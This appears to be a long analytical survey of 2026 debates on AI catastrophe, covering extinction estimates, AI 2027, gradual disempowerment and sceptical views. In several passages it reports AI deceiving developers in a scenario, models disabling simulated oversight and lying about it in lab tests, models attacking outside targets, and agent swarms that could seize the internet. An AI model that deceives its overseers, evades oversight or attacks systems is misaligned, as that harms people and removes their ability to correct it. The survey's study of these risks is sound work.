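Yampolskiy said on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that safe superintelligence is like a perpetual motion machine, and that he is publishing further proofs to convince people that control is an "impossibility result". If he is right, more money and cleverer researchers would not make superintelligence safe.

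MIRI's Soares, by contrast, says that nothing in principle prevents people from making an AI that does good things, though MIRI thinks the work could take several generations of researchers. A long enough delay could therefore save everyone if MIRI is right, but on Yampolskiy's view it would only postpone the disaster, so people must never build a superintelligence. He wants developers to make narrow AI instead, meaning systems for particular jobs, according to The Singju Post's (2026) introduction to another of his interviews.

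One reason to think control must eventually fail is that it has to last forever. If there is a 1% chance of a fatal failure every year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.99^100, or about 37%, and the chance of surviving a thousand years is about 0.004%. But the yearly risk may not stay constant. If it started at 1% and halved every ten years as people learned more, the chance of never having a fatal failure would be about 82%.

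The comparison with perpetual motion is also a strong claim, because physicists reject such machines on the basis of laws tested for well over a century, and there are no comparable laws of intelligence. Impossibility proofs about software usually concern all possible programs. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will ever finish running, yet programmers routinely prove that particular programs will. Similarly, even if nobody can verify every possible AI, people might still be able to build one that they can verify. Nobody has shown that a superintelligence could be verified, so Yampolskiy may turn out to be right, but an estimate of 99.99% leaves only a 1 in 10,000 chance that he is wrong.

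He says he added the extra nines because he keeps meeting people who expect doom for reasons independent of his own. That would be a good reason to raise his estimate if those reasons really were independent, and if he also lowered it whenever he met someone with an independent reason to expect survival.

### AI 2027 and the proposal to wait until 2040

*AI 2027*, which the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in April 2025, presents similar worries as a story with specific dates. Its authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen. In the story, a fictional American company automates its programming and then its AI research during 2027, and its systems become superintelligent within months. The story splits into two endings after staff find evidence that their best model is deceiving them. In one, the company keeps racing against China, and the AI kills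 humanity in 2030. In the other, the company slows down and builds a safer system, and people survive, although a small group gains enormous power.

Semafor summarises the forecast as "Humanity doesn't make it", which leaves out the second ending. Kokotajlo put his own probability of doom at 70–80% in April 2025, but his story differs from the MIRI view in a way that matters for policy. Collier notes that people who find the story plausible expect several competing AIs to grow more capable and more power-seeking over some years, giving humans many chances to catch them.

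In December 2025 the authors published a new model that put the full automation of programming a few years later than their original one. By July 2026 the AI Futures Project was describing 2030 as the year superintelligence would arrive if governments did not act. The story's near-term predictions have been more accurate. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), it correctly predicted how quickly coding agents would take over in early 2026. That is some reason to take the authors seriously about the speed of progress, but it doesn't test their claims about a superintelligence's goals.

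Their July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is a recommendation and not a forecast. The US and China agree to a slowdown that each can verify, and superintelligence arrives around 2040. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists its principles:

- Governments prohibit a rapid "intelligence explosion" in which AI systems do the research that improves them.
- Developers publish what happens in their most advanced training centres, including their training and alignment methods.
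- Several companies in several countries reach similar levels of ability, so that no single project gets far ahead.
- If the deal collapses, the computing power added under it gets destroyed, for example through kill switches that the rival country controls.

Lawfare describes the method as "scenario scrutiny", which means writing out in detail how a policy might work to find its weak points. Detail can also make a story seem more likely than it is, since every added event has to happen for the story to come true. The authors know the politics are against them, but Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that they should still recommend the best course, even to people who will probably ignore the advice.

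MIRI wants stricter limits than Kokotajlo and his co-authors, who are betting that fourteen years of slower and more open research would be enough. MIRI calls for a halt to all progress towards superintelligence, at least until there is a scientific consensus that people can build one without destroying themselves, and the book proposes international monitoring of anyone who owns more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024. If alignment takes several generations, 2040 is much too soon, and spreading the technology among more companies would mean more places where it could go wrong.

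## The view that catastrophe is a serious but reducible risk

Many prominent AI researchers think a catastrophe is likely enough to demand urgent action, but that people can make it much less likely. The best known are Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate; Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report; and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. They share many of MIRI's worries about what could go wrong, but are more hopeful that careful developers and governments could prevent it.

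### What they estimate

Hinton's latest estimate, which he gave to the *Guardian* in October 2026, is a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction in the coming decades, according to *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). He said he was not making a prediction and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen. He noted that people would refuse to get into a car that had a 10% chance of rolling over. A month earlier, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had complained that Hinton's number was not based on science or research.

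Hinton partly agrees with Huang. On the BBC's *Newsnight* in September, he called 10% a not unreasonable estimate but added that nobody knows how to make a good one, as 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026) reports. He also said it would be silly to put the chance at only 1%, which is hard to reconcile with that caveat.

His estimate of when the danger could arrive has changed more than his estimate of how likely it is. He told *Newsnight* that he once expected it in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now perhaps in ten or fewer. A 10% chance spread evenly over 30 years is about 0.35% a year, but spread over ten years it is about 1%, roughly three times the annual risk.

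Bengio's position is harder to quantify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which he chaired, contains no personal estimate from him and carries a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the chair's views. In the foreword, he writes that the pace of progress "raises daunting challenges" but that working with the other experts has left him hopeful.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, and argues that the right choices can make the risks "very small". That outcome depends on what companies and governments do, so his view is not a low estimate of the risk on their current path. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he had dismissed "doomerism" as often exaggerated in an essay that January, but also wrote that real danger was considerably closer than in 2023.

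Some of his employees do give numbers. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he thought the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade was above 10%. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces his post alongside others from current and former laboratory staff. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he did not know his probability of literal extinction, but that humanity would be lucky to avoid all the ways AI could go badly. Chivers reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) that the safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon.

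| Person | Date | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hinton | October 2026 | Human extinction | Coming decades | 10–20% |
| Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Next decade | More than 10% |
| Christiano | September 2026 | Irreversible loss of control | "Very near term" | "Meaningful risk" |
| Amodei | November 2026 | Risks from AI in general | None given | "Very small" if people make the right choices |
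| Bengio | February 2026 | Risks from general-purpose AI | None given | No personal estimate in the report he chairs |

### Misuse by small groups

Small groups that want to cripple a country's computer networks or start an epidemic have usually lacked the skilled staff that a state can employ. Experts are expensive, and they may refuse or go to the police. If an AI system can supply the expertise, many more groups could attempt such attacks.

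The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues report that in one competition an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and that criminals and state-associated attackers already use AI in their operations. In *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, Veiga (2026) describes a 2025 attack in which hackers used Anthropic's AI against about 30 companies and government agencies. The hackers were very likely a Chinese state-sponsored group, so the attack is better evidence of what states can do with AI's help than of whether an amateur could do the same.

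Experts disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more from these tools. Defenders can use the tools to find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them. But a hospital has to be sure that an AI security tool won't break its systems, which an attacker doesn't have to worry about.

The evidence on biological weapons is more mixed. One study found that an AI model outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. Answering questions well is different from succeeding in a laboratory, so researchers also run "uplift" studies, which compare people who have an AI system with people who have only the internet. Most early uplift studies found little or no benefit, but they were small and tested models that soon became outdated. A later study found that a model without the relevant safeguards helped people substantially. All these studies use harmless substitute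 tasks, partly because laws and treaties limit what researchers can test.

In the work that Bengio and colleagues review, some experts think novices would still fail because they need equipment, regulated materials and practical skill. Others suspect that AI mainly makes trained people more efficient. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices. This was a sensible precaution, but it does not show that the models would have helped.

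Misuse is probably the easier of the two routes to reduce, because an attacker has to get past many people and systems. Companies can filter requests and close accounts, suppliers can screen orders, and health agencies can watch for unusual outbreaks. Three safeguards that each miss one attempt in ten would together let through only one in a thousand if their failures were unrelated, but still one in ten if the same trick defeated all three. However, a survey of 375 biological AI tools found that only 3% had any safeguards. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can also remove its safeguards.

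### Loss of control in a race

Hinton argues that AI could threaten people even without a malicious user. In Ma's *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (2026), he says a system "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people", an argument known as instrumental convergence. Amodei and many researchers at AI laboratories point to competition and to AI systems that do AI research as reasons nobody would correct the problem in time.

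Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI models have gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. By September 2026, he thought progress had been drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement.

Suppose a safety team needs three months to examine a new model. If the company produces a model every six months, the team can finish examining each one before the next arrives. If automated research cuts the interval to one month, the company will have produced three newer models by the time the team reports on the first. The company could wait for the team, but it would fall behind any rival that didn't wait.

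Bengio and colleagues say that a loss of control could happen only if AI systems had sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them against human control, and access to places where they could do harm. They concluded from evidence published before December 2025 that existing systems lacked the capabilities. Models had disabled simulated oversight in laboratory tests and then made false statements about it, but they usually failed in basic ways or got caught. They also lost track of long tasks.

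That last weakness has been shrinking. The length of task that agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is more than a tenfold increase every two years. The review also predates the July 2026 incidents, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked outside targets, so its account of current systems is somewhat dated.

Some experts think AI will never have the abilities needed to cause a catastrophe, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first. Others consider human extinction plausible. They disagree about how capable future systems will be, how those systems will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. Much of the case for optimism is that people can choose where to deploy AI. A company can refuse to let an agent run a power grid or spend money without approval. But the competition that speeds up research also rewards companies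 for giving AI more access.

### The public statements and how the press reported them

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such ...". Hinton, Bengio, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman all signed it. The statement includes no probability, date or policy proposal, so people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both sign it. Veiga's Associated Press article quotes a version without "other societal-scale risks such as", a small change that makes it less clear that the signatories saw AI as one large risk among several.

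In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies warned that AI research could soon accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", though they did not mention extinction. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development.

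*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the workers' statement does not yet ask any company to slow down, although *Fortune*'s headline said that "more than 1,200" of them wanted help with "an AI slowdown plan". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had talked to wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself. The number of signatures shows that the worry is common in the industry, but not what share of employees hold it.

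Individual employees were blunter in September. Jacob Coxon, who had worked for three years on pretraining (the first and largest stage of building a model) at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could kill everyone before the decade is over. He was describing what his colleagues thought possible and gave no probability. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and added his own estimate of more than 10% within ten years. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

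Some reporters soon confused the two posts. Veiga and 凤凰网 attribute a 10% estimate to Coxon, whereas Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* correctly credits "more than 10%" to Hubinger. The attribution matters because Hubinger still worked at Anthropic and was responsible for research on the problem. According to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, Coxon later gave the BBC a stronger warning, that without a slowdown there was "a strong chance that we could all die in the immediate future".

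Days later, Amodei published his first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as badly aligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which would be a major harm event by LEAP's definition but much less severe than extinction. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*, summarised the essay for Axios in less conditional terms, as a warning that swarms of agents could take over the internet in as little as six months.

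Amodei writes that companies must improve their models more slowly, but he adds that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His plan has three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. He thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

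Amodei's November essay proposes legislation and reports some voluntary measures. One measure, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), was to delay the pretraining of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The company's other research continued.

### The charge of self-interest

Critics mainly suspect that these warnings are advertising, because a product that could end the world must be very powerful, and that large AI companies want rules that suit them and burden their competitors. After the 2023 statement, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru objected that some of the people warning about AI had also invested billions of dollars in it. Quartz wrote that Amodei's January essay, which describes future AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", also reads as a positioning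 statement.

The marketing theory does not fit the September posts very well. Hubinger said publicly that Anthropic had no plan for the central safety problem while the company was preparing to sell shares. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, wrote that he would give up his equity for a 1% better chance of surviving, and that he and his colleagues were simply scared. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. A company could still benefit from warnings that its staff sincerely believe, so sincerity does not fully answer the critics.

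Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a more careful version of the complaint. He thinks Amodei believes what he writes, but points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. He argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would require rivals to adopt practices Anthropic already follows.

Karpf's best example is the plan for embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but governments require banks to accept supervisors and can fine banks. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He predicts that an evaluator who sits beside employees earning that much, and earns a fifth of it, will eventually apply for a job there. Paying evaluators the same salaries with money from Anthropic's backers would make them dependent in another way.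 He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in scandal.

Amodei's November essay, published after Karpf's criticism, answers part of it. He proposes that the law require evaluators and that the government be able to block dangerous models. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he also says that states should be free to pass stricter rules in most areas and that complying with a federal law should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company that mainly wanted protection would probably ask for the opposite. Testing requirements can still favour large companies, which can more easily afford them, but how much would depend on the bill's details.

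AI companies' self-interest is a good reason to keep them from writing or enforcing their own rules, but not to dismiss the risk. Whether AI systems could escape control does not depend on who profits from the claim that they could.

### Whether a cautious developer should stay at the frontier

Critics also ask why people who think AI could kill everyone continue to build it. One answer is that one company would achieve little by stopping on its own. Anthropic has said that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing (quoted in Downes, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). If the new front-runner were less careful, the pause could even make the world more dangerous.

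Amodei also makes the more ambitious claim that a careful company can improve its competitors' practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks new employees who chose it for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He thinks the effect is stronger when Anthropic is in the lead, but acknowledges that leading also speeds up the whole field.

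Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's success encourages other companies to copy its safety practices but also to race towards superintelligence, and that the second effect could outweigh the first. He considers even the best current practices badly inadequate. He adds that Amodei admits a company can exert some of the same influence from second place.

Amodei and Mowshowitz disagree about whether Anthropic makes the industry careful enough to outweigh any speeding up of the race. Suppose, hypothetically, that the chance of catastrophe would be 20% without Anthropic, and that its example makes the industry careful enough to cut that to 15%. If its presence also speeds up the race enough to raise the risk by a third, the chance is back at 20%. Nobody can measure either effect, because nobody can observe an AI industry without Anthropic. Amodei says the company's record of giving up revenue and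 parts of its lead supports the strategy, while Mowshowitz thinks it has sometimes done the right thing when that required a sacrifice and sometimes has not.

Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. Keeping that promise depends on whether a company with so much to lose would recognise the evidence for that conclusion. Anthropic evidently did not consider Hubinger's admission that there is no plan for superintelligence enough reason to stop.

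The six-week delay is a small test of how much one company can do. Amodei calls it very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's model estimates a median resulting delay in dangerous capabilities of only two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. The model depends on uncertain assumptions about how AI research speeds up, but a small effect is plausible because the company's other research continues while the training run is on hold.

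One measure that looks more promising is Amodei's suggestion that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. Lifland estimates that such a rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which Lifland thinks would gain about two weeks if the company kept it up as AI research accelerates.

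Lifland believes that the risk can become very small only after many years of slower development, and that the American lead over China is far too short for that. He therefore wants the US to pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume research only if the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

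Both plans have met resistance. President Trump rejected a slowdown after the September essay because he wanted to keep America's lead, and China's foreign ministry called the talk of danger "fearmongering", TechRadar reports. Hinton expects governments to cooperate eventually, since none of them wants AI to replace people, but he is not sure they will in time.

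## The view that people could lose control of society gradually

Some researchers think the worst outcome could happen without an attack, an escaped AI or any single disaster. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could permanently lose their influence over society through steady progress in AI, even if no system ever plots against them. They consider this loss itself an existential catastrophe.

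### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments, companies and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people control them openly, by voting or by spending their money elsewhere. They stress that every large institution has also needed human work and thought. An army needs soldiers who will obey, a factory needs workers who are well enough to turn up, and a ministry needs clerks, any of whom might leak a document or refuse to sign one. This need has given people some influence even where they cannot vote, though it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

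AI could remove this need for people in all three systems. In the economy, it could replace workers first and then the managers who decide what to make and buy. As wages shrank, people would direct a smaller share of spending. In culture, ideas have had to appeal to people to spread, but AI systems could write, recommend and repeat most of what circulates. In government, software could assess taxes, draft laws and police the streets.

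An institution that no longer depends on people has less reason to give them what they want. Some institutions already profit from harming people, and AI would help them do it more efficiently. A betting company could have an AI agent study each customer and send them an offer on the evening they are most likely to give in.

Changes in one system also speed up changes in the others. A company that grows rich through automation can lobby for rules that favour more automation and pay for media that present it as inevitable. Any company or country that keeps people in charge for their own sake risks falling behind those that don't.

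Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. At first, people might get richer every year while controlling a smaller share of everything. Later, AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy until some could not afford to live. This last step needs more support than the earlier ones, because a very rich economy could keep everyone comfortable at little cost. People would have to lose nearly all their influence for that not to happen.

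### A state that hardly needs its taxpayers

Suppose a country raises $100 billion a year, $80 billion from taxes on people's wages and spending and $20 billion from AI companies. A general strike that stopped wages and spending for a month would cost the treasury about $6.7 billion, or nearly 7% of its annual revenue. Twenty years later, the country raises $200 billion, but only $20 billion of it comes from taxes on wages and spending. The same strike would then cost about $1.7 billion, less than 1% of revenue.

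Elections still take place. The government is twice as rich as before and may pay every citizen a generous income, but it has almost no financial reason left to keep people healthy, educated and willing to work. In a dry summer, a town and a data centre may need the same water. The data centre pays far more tax, though ministers may still side with the town because its residents vote. However, votes are now nearly all the leverage the residents have, and the data centre's owner can afford to campaign for those votes.

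Kulveit and colleagues compare such a country to a rentier state, which gets its income from oil or another resource and depends little on its taxpayers. Many rentier states are repressive, but Norway was already a stable democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969 and has remained one. However, Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals, police its streets and run its oil platforms, so its example only partly shows what would happen in a country that did not need its people to work.

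### Ordinary harms and a final shock

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) describes a different gradual route, in which smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She calls this type of existential risk "accumulative" and contrasts it with "decisive" risk, which comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence seizing the world's resources.

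In her example, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Criminals can hijack household devices, convincing fakes have made news hard to trust, and governments watch nearly everyone. None of these problems threatens humanity's survival by itself. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments cannot coordinate a response because hardly anyone believes what they hear, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

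A simpler case shows why the harms have to be considered together. Suppose a city can cope with ten days without electricity, and its engineers need four days to repair the grid after an attack. Shops then let AI manage their stock and keep less food, so the city can cope for only seven days. The engineers who know how to restart the grid by hand also retire, and repairs now take eight days. The city could have survived either change alone, because it could last seven days during a four-day repair, or ten days during an eight-day repair. With both changes, the food runs out a day before the power returns.

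Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is much more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that harm can spread fast, but the world also recovered from it. Her scenario gives a better account of how a collapse might start than of why nobody could ever rebuild.

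Her distinction is useful for choosing policies, because central control over the most advanced AI, similar to nuclear non-proliferation, might prevent a decisive catastrophe but fail to prevent an accumulative one. She recommends addressing accumulative risk through a network of regulators who watch different sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole banking system. If she is right, people who work on problems such as fraud or surveillance are also working on existential risk.

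### A small group with lasting power

Another concern is that a few people will use AI to take power and keep it, since automated forces would not refuse orders as soldiers, police and officials sometimes do. Grey and Segerie say a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove is an existential risk.

Both the Delphi panel and LEAP's forecasters took this danger seriously. Saeri and colleagues quote a Delphi expert who called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk" because the companies that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits.

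A seizure of power has the same underlying cause as gradual disempowerment, which is that institutions stop needing most people, but the two differ in who ends up in control. After a seizure of power, some humans still decide what happens, and what they want matters a great deal. In the gradual scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, even presidents and chief executives end up approving what their AI systems recommend, because those who overrule the systems lose to those who don't.

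The two also differ in how people might reverse them. Dictators can die, change their minds or fall out with their allies, and many past tyrannies ended in one of these ways. AI could make such endings rarer if the police never defect and software keeps enforcing a dead ruler's instructions. Gradual disempowerment has no ruler to overthrow, and no single person could undo it by changing their mind. But it would take years, and a legislature could still change course in the early stages.

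*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online response to the paper, estimates that gradual disempowerment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. This is only one person's guess, and the scenarios are hard to separate because a state that no longer needs its taxpayers would also be easier for a small group to seize.

### Votes, ownership and resistance

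Many critics doubt that people would lose control while they still own the companies and elect the governments. Shareholders can profit from a company without working there, and citizens can vote without paying much tax.

The main reply is that people can keep legal power after losing real power. The British government does much of its work in the King's name, but he decides almost none of it. Owners also depend on courts and police to enforce their rights, and most people own very little. The British monarchy is a fairly comforting example, though, because the people who took its power willingly let the royal family keep living in palaces.

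Voters may also stop understanding what they are voting on. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 5 to 20 years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore" in finance, politics or science. People could then keep all their formal rights but be unable to use them well.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the most detailed scholarly criticism. He objects that Kulveit and Kasirzadeh include only feedback that makes matters worse and treat the public as onlookers. People have resisted new technology before. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, rioters attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on AI. The workers AI displaces are often skilled professionals,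 who may organise better than the machine-breakers did. Jedlička also doubts that AI will spread in the same way everywhere, since the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions.

Jedlička is probably right that people will resist, but resistance may not work. He acknowledges that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. A strike puts pressure on an employer only if the employer needs the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-equipped security forces to deter a revolt. Resistance therefore has the best chance early on, while institutions still depend on people. Jedlička also thinks the mere expectation of superintelligence could cause severe social conflict before anyone builds it.

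### Whether aligned AI could represent people

Kulveit and colleagues mostly treat handing decisions to AI as a loss. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that well-aligned AI could give them more effective control over their lives. Every citizen could have an AI adviser that reads every bill and explains how it would affect her. If society were drifting towards disempowerment, millions of these advisers would warn people, who could then respond.

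Whether this works depends partly on whose interests the AI systems serve. The most powerful systems may belong to governments and companies, and may be aligned with those institutions rather than with the people affected. Good advice also doesn't give people leverage. Advisers might correctly warn the residents of the town in the dry summer that they will lose their water, but the residents could still be unable to prevent it.

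Competition also makes this difficult, because companies that would prefer to keep people in charge may still automate to keep up with their rivals. This argument is strong when countries compete, since no world government can make them all stop. It is weaker within one country, where a legislature that still answers to voters can pass laws that apply to every company.

*The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, a commentary on the paper, says success would require people to keep effective control over the future even though AI was better than them at essentially everything, by a growing margin. The alternative is to plan for a future that humans do not control but that is still good for them, which the commentary describes as possible but very hard.

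### How anyone could tell

Critics also complain that the mechanism is hard to test. Its early stages look much like successful automation, with rising incomes and better services. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking measures such as AI's share of economic output and the share of major company decisions that AI systems make. Kasirzadeh suggests running computer simulations and looking for early warning signs.

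These measures would show how much AI is replacing people, but not whether people are losing influence as a result. Even clear evidence of job losses would fit both a harmless transition and a dangerous one. A more informative test would be whether governments pay less attention to what voters want as less government revenue comes from voters. If several countries came to get most of their revenue from taxes on AI companies and their policies still followed public opinion, that would be strong evidence against the theory. But by the time such evidence existed, it might be late to act on it.

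### The November 2026 argument

AI executives began to argue about this in public in the autumn of 2026. In October, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told a Harvard audience that the industry had largely accepted a future in which AI increasingly controls companies and governments. He said people did not necessarily think this was good. "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable," he said, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Ball urged his listeners to reject that consensus. In November he published a version of the lecture as *The Silent Consensus*, noting that the views were his own and not necessarily OpenAI's.

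Teslo (2026) gives an example of this resignation in *Handing over humanity*. An unnamed person who builds AI at a major laboratory told her he expected humanity to be permanently disempowered under an AI he hoped would be benevolent. He did not prefer this outcome, but he thought it much better than everyone dying.

*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reasoned that once AI is demonstrably better than people at curing diseases or preventing disasters, it would be irrational or even unethical to refuse. Supporters compare this to letting self-driving cars take over once they are safer than human drivers.

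The report relied on unnamed sources for views inside the company, but it also cited public remarks by Amodei. In February he said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

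Rival executives had already expressed the opposing view, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's Sam Altman said, "I want people to have the agency over the future", and, according to Castro, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or ...". He said he opposes letting AI govern but often supports letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Mills's *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026) quotes him complaining that rivals repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their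 products". Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei. Axios stood by its reporting, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks.

Despite their quarrel, the executives all say that people should have the final say over society, and they all sell systems that do more and more of its work. Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks is reasonable, but it does not answer Kulveit and colleagues, who think people could lose control through delegated tasks alone. Each decision to automate the work of a driver, a programmer or a tax inspector might be sensible, and people could still lose control without ever voting to give it up. Altman's and Wang's statements have the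 same problem. Amodei does accept some limits on delegation, saying it may make sense to slow or stop automation that threatens severe job disruption or lets AI build its successors without enough human supervision.

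## The view that social disruption is the main danger

Many people who doubt that AI will wipe out humanity still expect it to cause great harm. They belong to at least three groups with different reasons for their doubt, though reporters often call them all sceptics. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who oppose basing policy on extinction probabilities, expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. Yann LeCun, who helped develop the neural networks behind today's AI, thinks that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate and that engineers can design safe systems. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender think that companies exaggerate what AI can do and that talk of extinction draws attention away from the people AI already harms.

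### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that this does not require drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean minor. They consider superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, incoherent.

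Their central claim is that a long chain of events separates a new AI ability from its effects on society. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, divides the chain into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as large language models. Companies turn it into products, such as an AI code editor. Individuals start using them, and eventually organisations and laws change to suit them. Each stage has its own speed limit. For example, a model might draft a planning application in a minute, but a faster model won't get the house built sooner if the council meets once a month.

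Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) gives some evidence that adoption is slow. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Both figures are about chatbots and predate the agents of 2026, so they are weaker evidence of how companies are taking up agents.

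They apply the same reasoning to safety. They argue that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, which gives companies, regulators and users many chances to shape what happens. Many of the limits on an AI system should also lie outside it, so that the system can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, a bank that requires two employees to approve every large payment still requires two approvals after it buys a cleverer AI agent, though that agent may also be better at persuading the employees.

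### Resilience and its limits

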